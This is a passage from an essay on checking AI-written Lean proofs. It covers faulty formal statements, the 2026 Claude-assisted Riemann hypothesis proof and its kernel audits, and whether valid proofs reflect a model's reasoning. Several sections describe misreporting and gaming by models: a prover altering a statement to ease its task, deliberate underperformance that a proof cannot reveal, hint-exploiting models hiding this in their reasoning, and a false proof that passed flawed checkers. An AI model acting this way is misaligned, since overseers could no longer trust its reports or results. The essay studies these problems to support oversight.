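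Trying to derive a known consequence can reveal that a formal statement's conclusion is too weak. The 1983 Olympiad problem should imply that the inequality is strict for a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The short Lean version doesn't, because it allows equality for any triangle. Small calculations are a good way to expose Lean's conventions. In the FormalMATH problem about two sets, the set N should contain 1, which comes from b = 2, but it can be proved in Lean that it doesn't.

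Proving that a definition is equivalent to another one tests it more thoroughly than checking a single example. A mathematician checking the earlier faulty definition of prime numbers, which left out "greater than 1", could try to prove that a number is prime exactly when it has two divisors. The proof would fail for 1, which has only one divisor. Because the proof must cover every number, it can expose exceptions nobody thought to test.

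AI provers can also help find errors in formal statements. AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove and disprove the conjectures in the repository, and people inspect the results. According to *Formal Conjectures*, most of these results reveal errors in the statements. A disproof of an easy special case suggests a dropped condition, while a two-line proof of a famous conjecture suggests contradictory hypotheses or a trivial definition. But the method won't catch a wrong statement that is as hard to prove or disprove as the intended one.

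### Separating the statement from the proof

If the same system writes the statement and the proof, it can make its task easier by changing the statement, whether or not anyone intended this. People can prevent this by writing the statement before the search for a proof begins. Zhang and colleagues did so by giving their system of proof-writing agents, described earlier, the target theorems in a separate file. In another forum discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Jason Rute recommends that the Lean community prepare such files for many open problems. He mentions that they would expose authors who declare contradictory assumptions above a theorem so that the theorem's own text looks right.

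The statements in *Formal Conjectures* have already served this purpose. After Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed that it disproves the version already in the repository. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also used the repository's existing statement, changing only details such as imports and notation. This is good evidence that nobody adapted the statement to suit the proof, but it doesn't rule out an honest mistake. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that in September 2026 reviewers still had to check that the statement matched the mathematical claim. The repository's contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements. Almost half misrepresented the source, for example by omitting a hypothesis, and about a third came from the way Lean represents numbers and operations.

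Two people can look for honest mistakes by formalizing the same question independently and then trying to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. ProofNet has an example of two such versions in an exercise about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. ProofNet first used its own definition because Mathlib didn't have one, and a later version uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians switch between the two without comment, but Lean requires a proof that they agree. If one version had a misplaced bracket or a wrong quantifier, the proof would probably fail. This comparison can't find a mistake that both people made, such as misreading an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

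Khaitan and colleagues used a less laborious comparison, translating each Lean statement back into English as HERMES does. This caught a draft that had dropped part of a conclusion and another in which a missing change of scale would have made a hypothesis vacuous. The final versions all passed, including the two that had exploited missing conditions. Those conditions were already missing from the English question, so accurate back-translations matched it, and only someone who knew what the question was for could have noticed the omission.

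### Whether short statements are easy to read

Miranda's division of labour, in which a person reads only the short statement, seems to make the specification gap manageable. For some theorems it does. Written out in Lean, Fermat's Last Theorem says:

```
∀ n > 2, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 →
  a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reader can check the statement in a few minutes without knowing any of the mathematics in the proof. She needs to understand only natural numbers, addition and powers. The statement contains no subtraction or division, which could surprise her.

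Other statements look just as short but depend on many layers of new definitions. Yanahama and Sannai examined a project that formalizes Carleson's theorem, a result about representing functions as sums of waves. The classical form of the theorem leaves five declarations to read. An intermediate result in the same project, called forest_complement, leaves 105, because it uses concepts that mathematicians invented for the proof. Wick's theorem, a result from quantum field theory in a physics library, leaves 94. If each declaration independently had a 1% chance of containing a fault that changes the theorem's meaning, the chance of at least one fault would be about 5% for the classical theorem and about 65% for forest_complement.

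Some questions need definitions that don't exist yet. In late 2025 Kevin Buzzard observed that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, couldn't be stated in Mathlib. The conjecture is that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and Mathlib had no definition of either. Khaitan and colleagues had similar trouble with geometric analysis, and they wrote the missing geometric facts into some of their harder theorems as named hypotheses. An overseer reading such a theorem has to judge whether those facts are true as well as whether the definitions are right.

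Even elementary statements need more than a quick reading. Erdős problem 480 fits on one line, yet someone excluded the wrong variable when formalizing it. A few sanity theorems can test an elementary statement with little effort, but a statement built on layers of definitions needs tests at every layer. It also needs readers who know both Lean and the subject, which is why *Formal Conjectures* requires reviewers with both kinds of knowledge to check every new statement. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow considered it very hard for an average referee to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a new paper, even when the author is honest and cooperative. He suggested that the Lean community concentrate for now on well-known open problems, where many people can examine the same statement.

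## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked before it was understood

The Riemann hypothesis is the best known of the open problems that Chow had in mind. Mathlib's formal statement of it had been public for more than a year when Levent Alpöge released a claimed proof on 20 November 2026. The argument, which he had found with Claude, takes up 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He published a four-page note with it, but no paper.

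The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits the error in a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below a given number. For numbers up to a trillion, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes and, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), is off by 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x is less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million.

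Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so the degree limits the number of solutions. But he used derivatives to show how many times the polynomial vanishes, which has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced the derivatives with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The work took about six weeks.

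Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also wrote that a full written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this was a joke and apologized, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). An author who can't explain the key steps of an ordinary paper gives a referee a good reason to stop reading, but mathematicians could check this theorem without asking Alpöge anything.

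### Mathlib's definition, clause by clause

Alpöge didn't have to write the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a version in Mathlib. Slightly tidied, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The first line of the statement lets s be any complex number. A complex number corresponds to a point on a plane, and s.re is its real part, the horizontal coordinate. The three conditions marked with underscores restrict which points the claim covers, and the last line is the claim.

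The first condition, riemannZeta s = 0, limits the claim to the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, whose positions determine how far the count of primes differs from the estimate.

The second condition excludes the trivial zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is zero at each of these points, but none of them has real part 1/2, so the statement would be false without this condition. Because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the condition uses n + 1 to make the list begin at −2.

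The third condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite. Lean still assigns the function a value there, and if that value were 0, it would create a zero that the actual function doesn't have. Mathlib's value at 1 is about −0.98, so the condition is unnecessary but harmless.

The conclusion is that s has real part 1/2. Since s.re is a real number, Lean treats 1 / 2 as division of real numbers and doesn't round it down to 0.

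The remaining risk is in riemannZeta. Textbooks usually introduce the function as a sum:

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

This works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and the hypothesis is about zeros outside that region. Mathlib therefore uses a less familiar definition that covers the whole plane. It also proves that the function equals the sum wherever the real part is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so a mistake in the definition would have made at least one of these theorems unprovable. A reader who can't follow the definition can rely on the two theorems instead.

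### Completed and unfinished checks

At first, mathematicians could say only that the files compiled. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was among those who reported this on Lean's forum. But Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* noted that somebody still had to confirm the statement and the axioms.

In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof (Mint, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann*, they had confirmed that the theorem used Mathlib's existing definition. Two independent tools had found that the theorem exactly matched the version stated in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which several checkers had accepted.

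Sutherland kept a public log of his own checks. On 22 November they stood as follows:

| Check | State | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | Finished | Missing or broken parts |
| Rebuilding on a machine with no network | Finished, with an identical export | An export that doesn't come from the published files |
| Axiom audit of the five main theorems | Finished, with only the three standard axioms | `sorry`, added axioms, calculations outside the kernel |
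| Comparing the five statements | Finished | A different theorem under the right name |
| Official kernel, file by file | Finished | Declarations that the kernel never checked |
| Lean4Lean, file by file | Finished | Some flaws in the official kernel |
| Nanoda, full export | Finished in 27 min 42 s | Flaws in the official kernel, malformed compiled files |
| Con-leche, full export | Finished in 3 min 15 s | The same |
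| Official kernel, full export | Still running | Malformed compiled files |
| End-to-end run | Still running | Mistakes in passing results between the other checks |

The running times come from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, which also reports that five files exceeded Lean4Lean's limit on computing steps but passed after Sutherland raised it. The export was over 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

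The two unfinished runs mattered less than they might seem to, because Nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the full export, which is inert text. A file-by-file check instead reads compiled files, which Böving had warned people never to load from someone they distrust. The joint statement listed the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, although Sutherland's own run was still going a day later. Many people were running checks, so someone else may have finished first.

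Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is somewhat less reassuring after July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which passed two kernels by using a different flaw in each. But this proof passed more checkers, and the joint statement notes that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. (ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof as well, probably by mistake, given the flaws people found in it that summer.) To test the definition further, Sutherland tried to use the theorem to prove statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

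The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Alpöge himself called the timing "horrible". Sceptics could reasonably question the company's motives, but they could check the proof themselves by downloading the files and running nanoda.

The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. For example, the zeros of 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + … help show how evenly the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. Sutherland's checks covered this version too, so an overseer who needs it can rely on his log but not on the joint statement.

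### From 17 million lines to 113,000

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof. A project called rh-trim found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the library, while most of the rest built the mathematical tools for it. The proof was very indirect, but little of it was unused. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that removing everything the main theorems didn't use would save only about 8%, and that the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

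On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions, again made with Claude. The compact one has about 113,000 lines, of which 76,000 are code and the rest comments and blank lines. The other has about 477,000 lines, including much explanation, and is meant for people to read. Sernau said that he expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then condensed it again. This let him remove repetition spread over many files. Some parts needed new arguments.

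The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The new version takes one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory if Mathlib is already compiled. It proves the same five main theorems from the same three axioms, and it passed Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own checks of the compact version the next day and found no errors.

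The rewrite is also some evidence that the original proof was sound. If the original had depended on an obscure kernel flaw, Sernau and Claude would probably have removed whatever exploited it when they flattened the argument and replaced parts of it. The evidence would be stronger if a different company had done the work with a different model.

The shorter proof still does not amount to an explanation. ITHome reports that no mathematician had read the new version through, and that Claude wrote all of its code and documentation. Rubinstein has begun an account in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step outline of the argument. It also mentions two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155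 pages, which relied heavily on AI too and which nobody has independently reviewed in full.

One of the central ideas in Rubinstein's outline is to construct objects that are divisible by a very large number but can't be very big. For whole numbers, these requirements quickly conflict, because a number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size. The proof uses a conflict of this kind to obtain bounds connected with the exponent 1/2.

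On 29 November AxiomMath announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its Lean proof assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms. An independent check the next day confirmed that there were exactly three, but someone still has to compare these axioms with the published theorems, so the extension is less certain than the original.

### Whether people must be able to read a proof

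Philosophers and computer scientists were already arguing about unreadable proofs in the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. A computer went through the cases, which were too many for a person to check by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko discussed the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. He imagined mathematicians on Mars whose colleague Simon is so brilliant that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Relying on a computer's output seemed to him the same kind of appeal to authority. He granted that people have better evidence for trusting computers, but that evidence comes from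 experience. He argued that if mathematicians accept the theorem on this basis, they have changed what they mean by a proof.

In the Riemann case, Claude resembles Simon, but nobody had to take its word. The checkers are programs that people can read and test, and several of them accepted the proof. Confidence in the checkers still comes from experience, as Tymoczko could reply, but so does confidence in human readers. The first version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, was surveyable in Tymoczko's sense and still contained a serious gap. When a proof is very long, running three good checkers on it may give a mathematician stronger grounds for believing the result than reading every page.

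In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different argument, against attempts to prove computer programs correct. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, finding mistakes along the way. They expected formal proofs of programs to be too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program, comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", and has no good reason to feel reassured.

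The events of November 2026 don't fit this account of belief very well. James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, in a report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Most of the reading, simplifying and extending came after people were convinced. But people had scrutinized the definition and the checkers a good deal beforehand, and without that scrutiny the verdict would have been much weaker evidence.

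The attention this proof received is also very unusual. De Millo and his colleagues could fairly point out that volunteers won't spend a week shortening the proof of an ordinary program, so most formal proofs will have to be convincing without that help.

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a colleague at Stanford released a 900-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and saw no major gaps, but the draft is incomplete and has no formal version. Mathematicians can read Masullo's argument but don't yet know whether it is right. They have very good reason to believe Alpöge's theorem, although they can't yet follow its proof. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand.

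HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes interviews, recorded before the proof appeared, in which several mathematicians considered a proof that is checked before it is understood. Jordan Ellenberg said that a Lean proof of 20 billion tokens that nobody could read wouldn't, for him, be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura thought that such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, as long as people confirmed the statement and several kernels agreed. Terence Tao remarked that solving a problem doesn't necessarily bring a clear explanation, and gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which still has no conceptually clear proof after fifty years.

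Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished two reasons why people might not understand a proof. It may be badly explained, or it may be too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. The second would be much worse for mathematics. The rewritten version suggests that much of the difficulty in Alpöge's proof comes from bad explanation, since an argument that shrinks by more than 99% in five days can't have needed all of its original length. OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, offers similar evidence. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł summarized that 49-page argument in half a page.

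How much the missing explanation matters depends on what someone wants the theorem for. One method for testing whether a number n is prime does a short calculation for each whole number below 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 calculations for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians had shown that the method never gives a wrong answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, so a programmer who relies on it needs only the theorem. Number theorists usually want more, because the Riemann hypothesis was already widely believed and they hoped a proof would show why the primes behave as they do. Maynard told reporters that he was "super excited" but found the proof "slightly unsatisfying".

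The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far taken neither side. Besides the two-year wait, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet and general acceptance among mathematicians, which is close to the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award the prize and that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules don't specify whether mathematicians can generally accept a proof that none of them has read.

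## Whether a valid proof shows how the model reasoned

A proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its written steps, and faithful if the model reached its answer by those steps. A proof can have either property without the other. Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's theorem before any of them had read its proof, and people are now writing explanations of it. Even a perfectly clear explanation might not show how Claude found the parts it worked out.

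Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. The right answer is no, because 7 × 13 = 91. Here are four ways in which the model could reach that answer and explain it:

| | The model used the steps it wrote | The model reached the answer another way |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | It tries 2, 3, 5 and 7, and finds that 7 × 13 = 91 | It remembers that 91 isn't prime, then writes out the same divisions |
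| Invalid steps | It applies a false rule that no number ending in 1 is prime | It remembers that 91 isn't prime, then writes that this is because the digits add up to an even number |

The number 11 is a counterexample to both of the bad arguments, and Lean would reject them and accept both of the valid ones. Neither checking the valid arguments in Lean nor reading them would show which one was written to justify a remembered answer, because the two texts may be identical.

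### Proof irrelevance

Lean's logic treats even visibly different proofs of a statement as equal:

```
theorem by_seven : ∃ d : Nat, 1 < d ∧ d < 91 ∧ d ∣ 91 :=
  ⟨7, by decide⟩
theorem by_thirteen : ∃ d : Nat, 1 < d ∧ d < 91 ∧ d ∣ 91 :=
  ⟨13, by decide⟩
example : by_seven = by_thirteen := rfl
```

Both theorems state that some number between 1 and 91 divides 91. One proof uses 7, the other uses 13, and the tactic `decide` does the arithmetic. The last line states that the two proofs are equal, and Lean accepts it because it treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. According to Lean's textbook, proofs "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true", where p is the statement proved.

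The rule saves mathematicians a lot of work. Suppose a function takes a number and a proof that the number isn't zero. Two people may prove this in different ways, but the function must give them the same result, so they don't need another theorem to show that their results agree.

Proof irrelevance limits what Lean's logic can distinguish, but people can still print the two proofs and see that they differ. The basic reason a checker's verdict doesn't show where a proof came from is that the kernel receives only the finished proof and the declarations it relies on, with no record of how the author thought of it. In Colboubrani's forum discussion, Niels Voss mentions that some similar proof assistants don't have proof irrelevance. Their verdicts are no more informative about a proof's origin, for the same reason.

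### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. Mathematicians have long kept the two apart. Archimedes found the volume of a sphere by imagining thin slices of it balanced on a lever, then published a geometric proof that didn't use the lever. He described the lever method in a letter to Eratosthenes, but people who had just the published proof could only guess at it.

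A formal proof can be even further from how a result was discovered. In 1982, Richard Hamilton proved that a certain class of curved three-dimensional spaces can be given a shape with the same curvature everywhere. He let the shape change according to an equation called the Ricci flow, rescaled it along the way, and showed that it settled down. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes a Lean proof that uses a later method. This proof magnifies the shape as the flow breaks down and relies on a theorem that Grigori Perelman proved about twenty years after Hamilton's paper, so it cannot be a record of how Hamilton found the result.

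Sometimes one AI model finds a proof and another formalizes it. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument and another model put it into Lean, so the Lean text can't be a direct record of the agents' reasoning. Hansen and his co-authors allege mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version. In one example Aryal gives, an estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives, while the formal result it cites uses five.

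A single model's plan and proof can also differ. DeepSeek's researchers had to reward their prover for keeping the claims from its prose plan in the final proof. But even if a plan matches its proof, or a paper matches its Lean version, both texts can leave out what led the model to its answer.

Automatic tactics such as `omega`, rather than the model, may generate parts of a formal proof. Aryal found that such tactics had generated 32% of the steps in OpenAI's proofs, compared with 9% in Mathlib.

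The most direct record of how a proof was found is a log kept by the software around the model. AlphaProof, for example, builds its proofs one tactic at a time, so a complete log would show every tactic it tried and how Lean responded. The log would record the search faithfully, but it wouldn't explain why the neural network suggested one tactic rather than another.

### Whether validity makes faithfulness unnecessary

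As with the shingling problem, a valid proof supports its conclusion however the model reached it. This suggests that an overseer can ignore the model's actual reasoning.

This argument is right about the truth of the theorem. 91 is composite even if the model picked its answer at random. Machine-checked proofs therefore have a large advantage over reasoning in prose, where an overseer who can't check every step has to rely partly on the model having reasoned honestly.

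The argument assumes that the checker is sound and that the formal statement is right. If either is in doubt, the model's reasoning matters again. For example, if a model's working notes discuss a parameter that the kernel fails to check, the overseer has good reason to distrust the resulting proof, even if the kernel accepts it.

The argument also fails when the overseer wants to know something other than whether the theorem is true, such as how the model will do on other tasks. The model's proof about 91 would look the same whether it tested divisors or remembered the answer. A model that tested divisors could use the same method on 8,633, which is 89 × 97, but one that remembered the answer might have no method to use.

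A model's own forecasts may not help much either. Khaitan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only 9. Lean accepted proofs for all 9, but an overseer could not have predicted the 78 failures from those proofs. The forecasts did help to rank the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. An overseer would learn more from the model's record on many similar problems, including its failures.

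An engineer may also want to know why the model proved this theorem and not another. Suppose she asks whether a footbridge is strong enough, and the model proves that it can carry 200 people. She can't tell from the proof whether the model took that number from the design brief or chose it after finding that the bridge would fail under 250. The theorem is true in both cases, but in the second the model has left out the most important thing it learned. She could ask for a proof about 250 people, but she would have to think of it herself.

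Finally, a model may withhold effort. It might prove that an error is below 10% and report that it couldn't do better, when it could have proved a limit of 1%. Lean can check a proof of the 10% limit, and it could check a proof that the 1% limit is false, but no proof in Lean can show that the model tried its best. If a second model proves the 1% limit, the overseer learns that a proof was possible, but not that the first model could have found it. The overseer would have more reason to suspect the first model if it proved the 1% limit as soon as someone changed its instructions or incentives.

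### Experiments on stated reasoning

An overseer would naturally read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to answer these other questions. Experiments since 2023 have tested how far she can trust this reasoning.

In one of the first such studies, Turpin and colleagues biased their questions towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an expert. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), biasing models towards wrong answers lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' detailed arguments for the wrong answers gave no sign of the bias.

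Chen and colleagues developed this into a standard test in 2025:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their experiment Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for rewards mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This suggests that a model trained on a checker's verdict might not admit to exploiting the checker.

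Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A language model acting as judge found that they had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. A second method of classification put the overall figure at 82.6%. The size of a model made little difference. The type of hint mattered more:

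| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than Chen and colleagues' but probably don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1, which both experiments tested, scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some of the unacknowledged switches may also have happened by chance. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model whose answer varied between attempts could have given the hinted one without being influenced by the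 hint.

Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A polished Lean proof is closer to a final answer than to a chain of thought, and its format doesn't require any mention of what prompted it.

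Researchers disagree about whether failing to mention a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for words associated with the hint can mislead. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a real argument for it. That argument could be an accurate but incomplete account of why the model chose the option. This is a fair objection to reading the test's results as rates of dishonesty, but an overseer who wants to predict what the model will do without the professor's opinion still needs to know that the opinion influenced the answer.

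Another kind of experiment avoids the problem by changing the reasoning itself. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, an error in one of them should often lead to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school word problems and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of more difficult reasoning tasks.

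Difficulty seems to explain most of this gap. Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the word problems but mostly verbal claims elsewhere. To check whether this difference mattered, they also altered numbers in an arithmetic task from the harder collection, and the model followed the error in 64.5% of cases. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a model's answers depend on its reasoning mainly when it can't answer correctly without it.

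In the remaining cases, the model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to tell these apart, but the share of cases it classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Two human readers agreed, in all 500 cases they examined, on whether the model had followed the error. The high rate of following the error on hard problems is therefore good evidence that the written reasoning can affect the answer, but the low rate on easy problems doesn't prove that it has no effect.

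Very few models could prove a hard theorem without working it out in writing, so their working notes probably matter to the result. The Lean file contains only what remains after the model has discarded its failed attempts and tidied up the rest, so an overseer who wants to know how the model reasoned should also ask for the notes.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". A formal proof would expose this contradiction, because in a consistent system at most one of the two claims can have a proof. The proof wouldn't show why the model tended to say yes. The paper also reports cases in which a model's reasoning contains nothing false but omits so much that nobody could predict the model's action from it. A Lean proof can have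 the same limitation, since it only has to include the steps that establish the theorem.

### What the shape of a proof reveals about its author

A proof's style might reveal something about the model that wrote it, even if the proof doesn't record how the model reasoned. Aryal's October 2026 study of AI-written proofs is the most detailed attempt to measure this. It compares a random sample of projects from OpenAI's library with Mathlib and with two projects in which people formalized particular research results.

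Aryal first trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code and measured how well it predicted other code. It predicted OpenAI's code less well than Mathlib's 94% of the time. But about three-quarters of the difference came from the names of theorems, assumptions and definitions, which reflect naming habits more than reasoning.

He then removed the names from the proof terms and counted how often each kind of step occurred. For example, a step that combines a = b and b = c to get a = c becomes "two equations give an equation". By this measure, OpenAI's proofs were 5.8 times as far from Mathlib as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of it. When he collapsed everything that an automatic tactic had generated into a single step, the figure fell to 3.7. For the human research projects it fell from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within Mathlib's normal variation. Some of OpenAI's remaining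 difference may come from its subject matter, because this comparison didn't match proofs by area of mathematics.

Choices unrelated to reasoning can affect the comparison. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with a newer tactic that does the same job, while OpenAI's library still uses `omega`. Counting the two tactics as different would have increased the measured distance by about 13%.

Another of Aryal's measures compares each proof with other versions of itself. An intermediate claim makes a proof shorter if the proof would otherwise repeat the same argument. Suppose the argument for a claim takes p steps and the proof uses the claim u times. Proving it once saves (u − 1) × p steps and adds roughly u + 1 steps for naming and citing it. For example, a 50-step claim used three times saves 100 steps and adds about 4. A claim used once saves no steps, and almost all the wasteful claims in OpenAI's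 proofs were used only once.

For each proof, Aryal calculated three sizes:

```
S = the size with every intermediate claim written out in full
A = the size with the best selection of the author's own claims
G = the size after naming any repeated part worth naming

realized share = (sum of log₂(S/A)) / (sum of log₂(S/G))
```

The sums run over all the proofs in a collection. If a collection had only one proof, with sizes of 400, 200 and 100, its author would have realized half of the available compression, because log₂ 2 = 1 and log₂ 4 = 2. The actual results were:

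| | All proofs | Proofs without automatic tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |

OpenAI's model often states claims that it uses only once and often fails to state claims that it could reuse. The second column matters most, because no author can reorganize the inside of a tactic-generated part. In that column, the gap between OpenAI's proofs and human ones is smaller but still large.

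So these features give some evidence about who wrote a collection of proofs. The evidence is weaker for a single proof, because the collections overlap and some apparent signs of machine authorship are signs of unfinished work. For example, claims that a proof never uses were as common in the human research projects as in OpenAI's library. The human comparison is also small, with 11 compiled parts from two efforts.

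The features show much less about how the model reasoned. When a proof states a claim and uses it only once, the model may have planned the proof in small pieces, its training may have rewarded such plans, or it may have written the claim before it was clear whether the claim would be useful. The finished proof would look the same in each case.

Anyone can also change these features without changing the theorem. Aryal mentions ProofOptimizer, a system that more than halves the length of AI-written proofs of competition problems. An overseer who had received only Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann proof couldn't have known from its shape how long the original was.

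## Proofs about software

An engineer who receives a program from an AI model needs to know how it will behave on every input, including those she hasn't tested. A proof can cover all of them, while tests can miss rare failures. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905).

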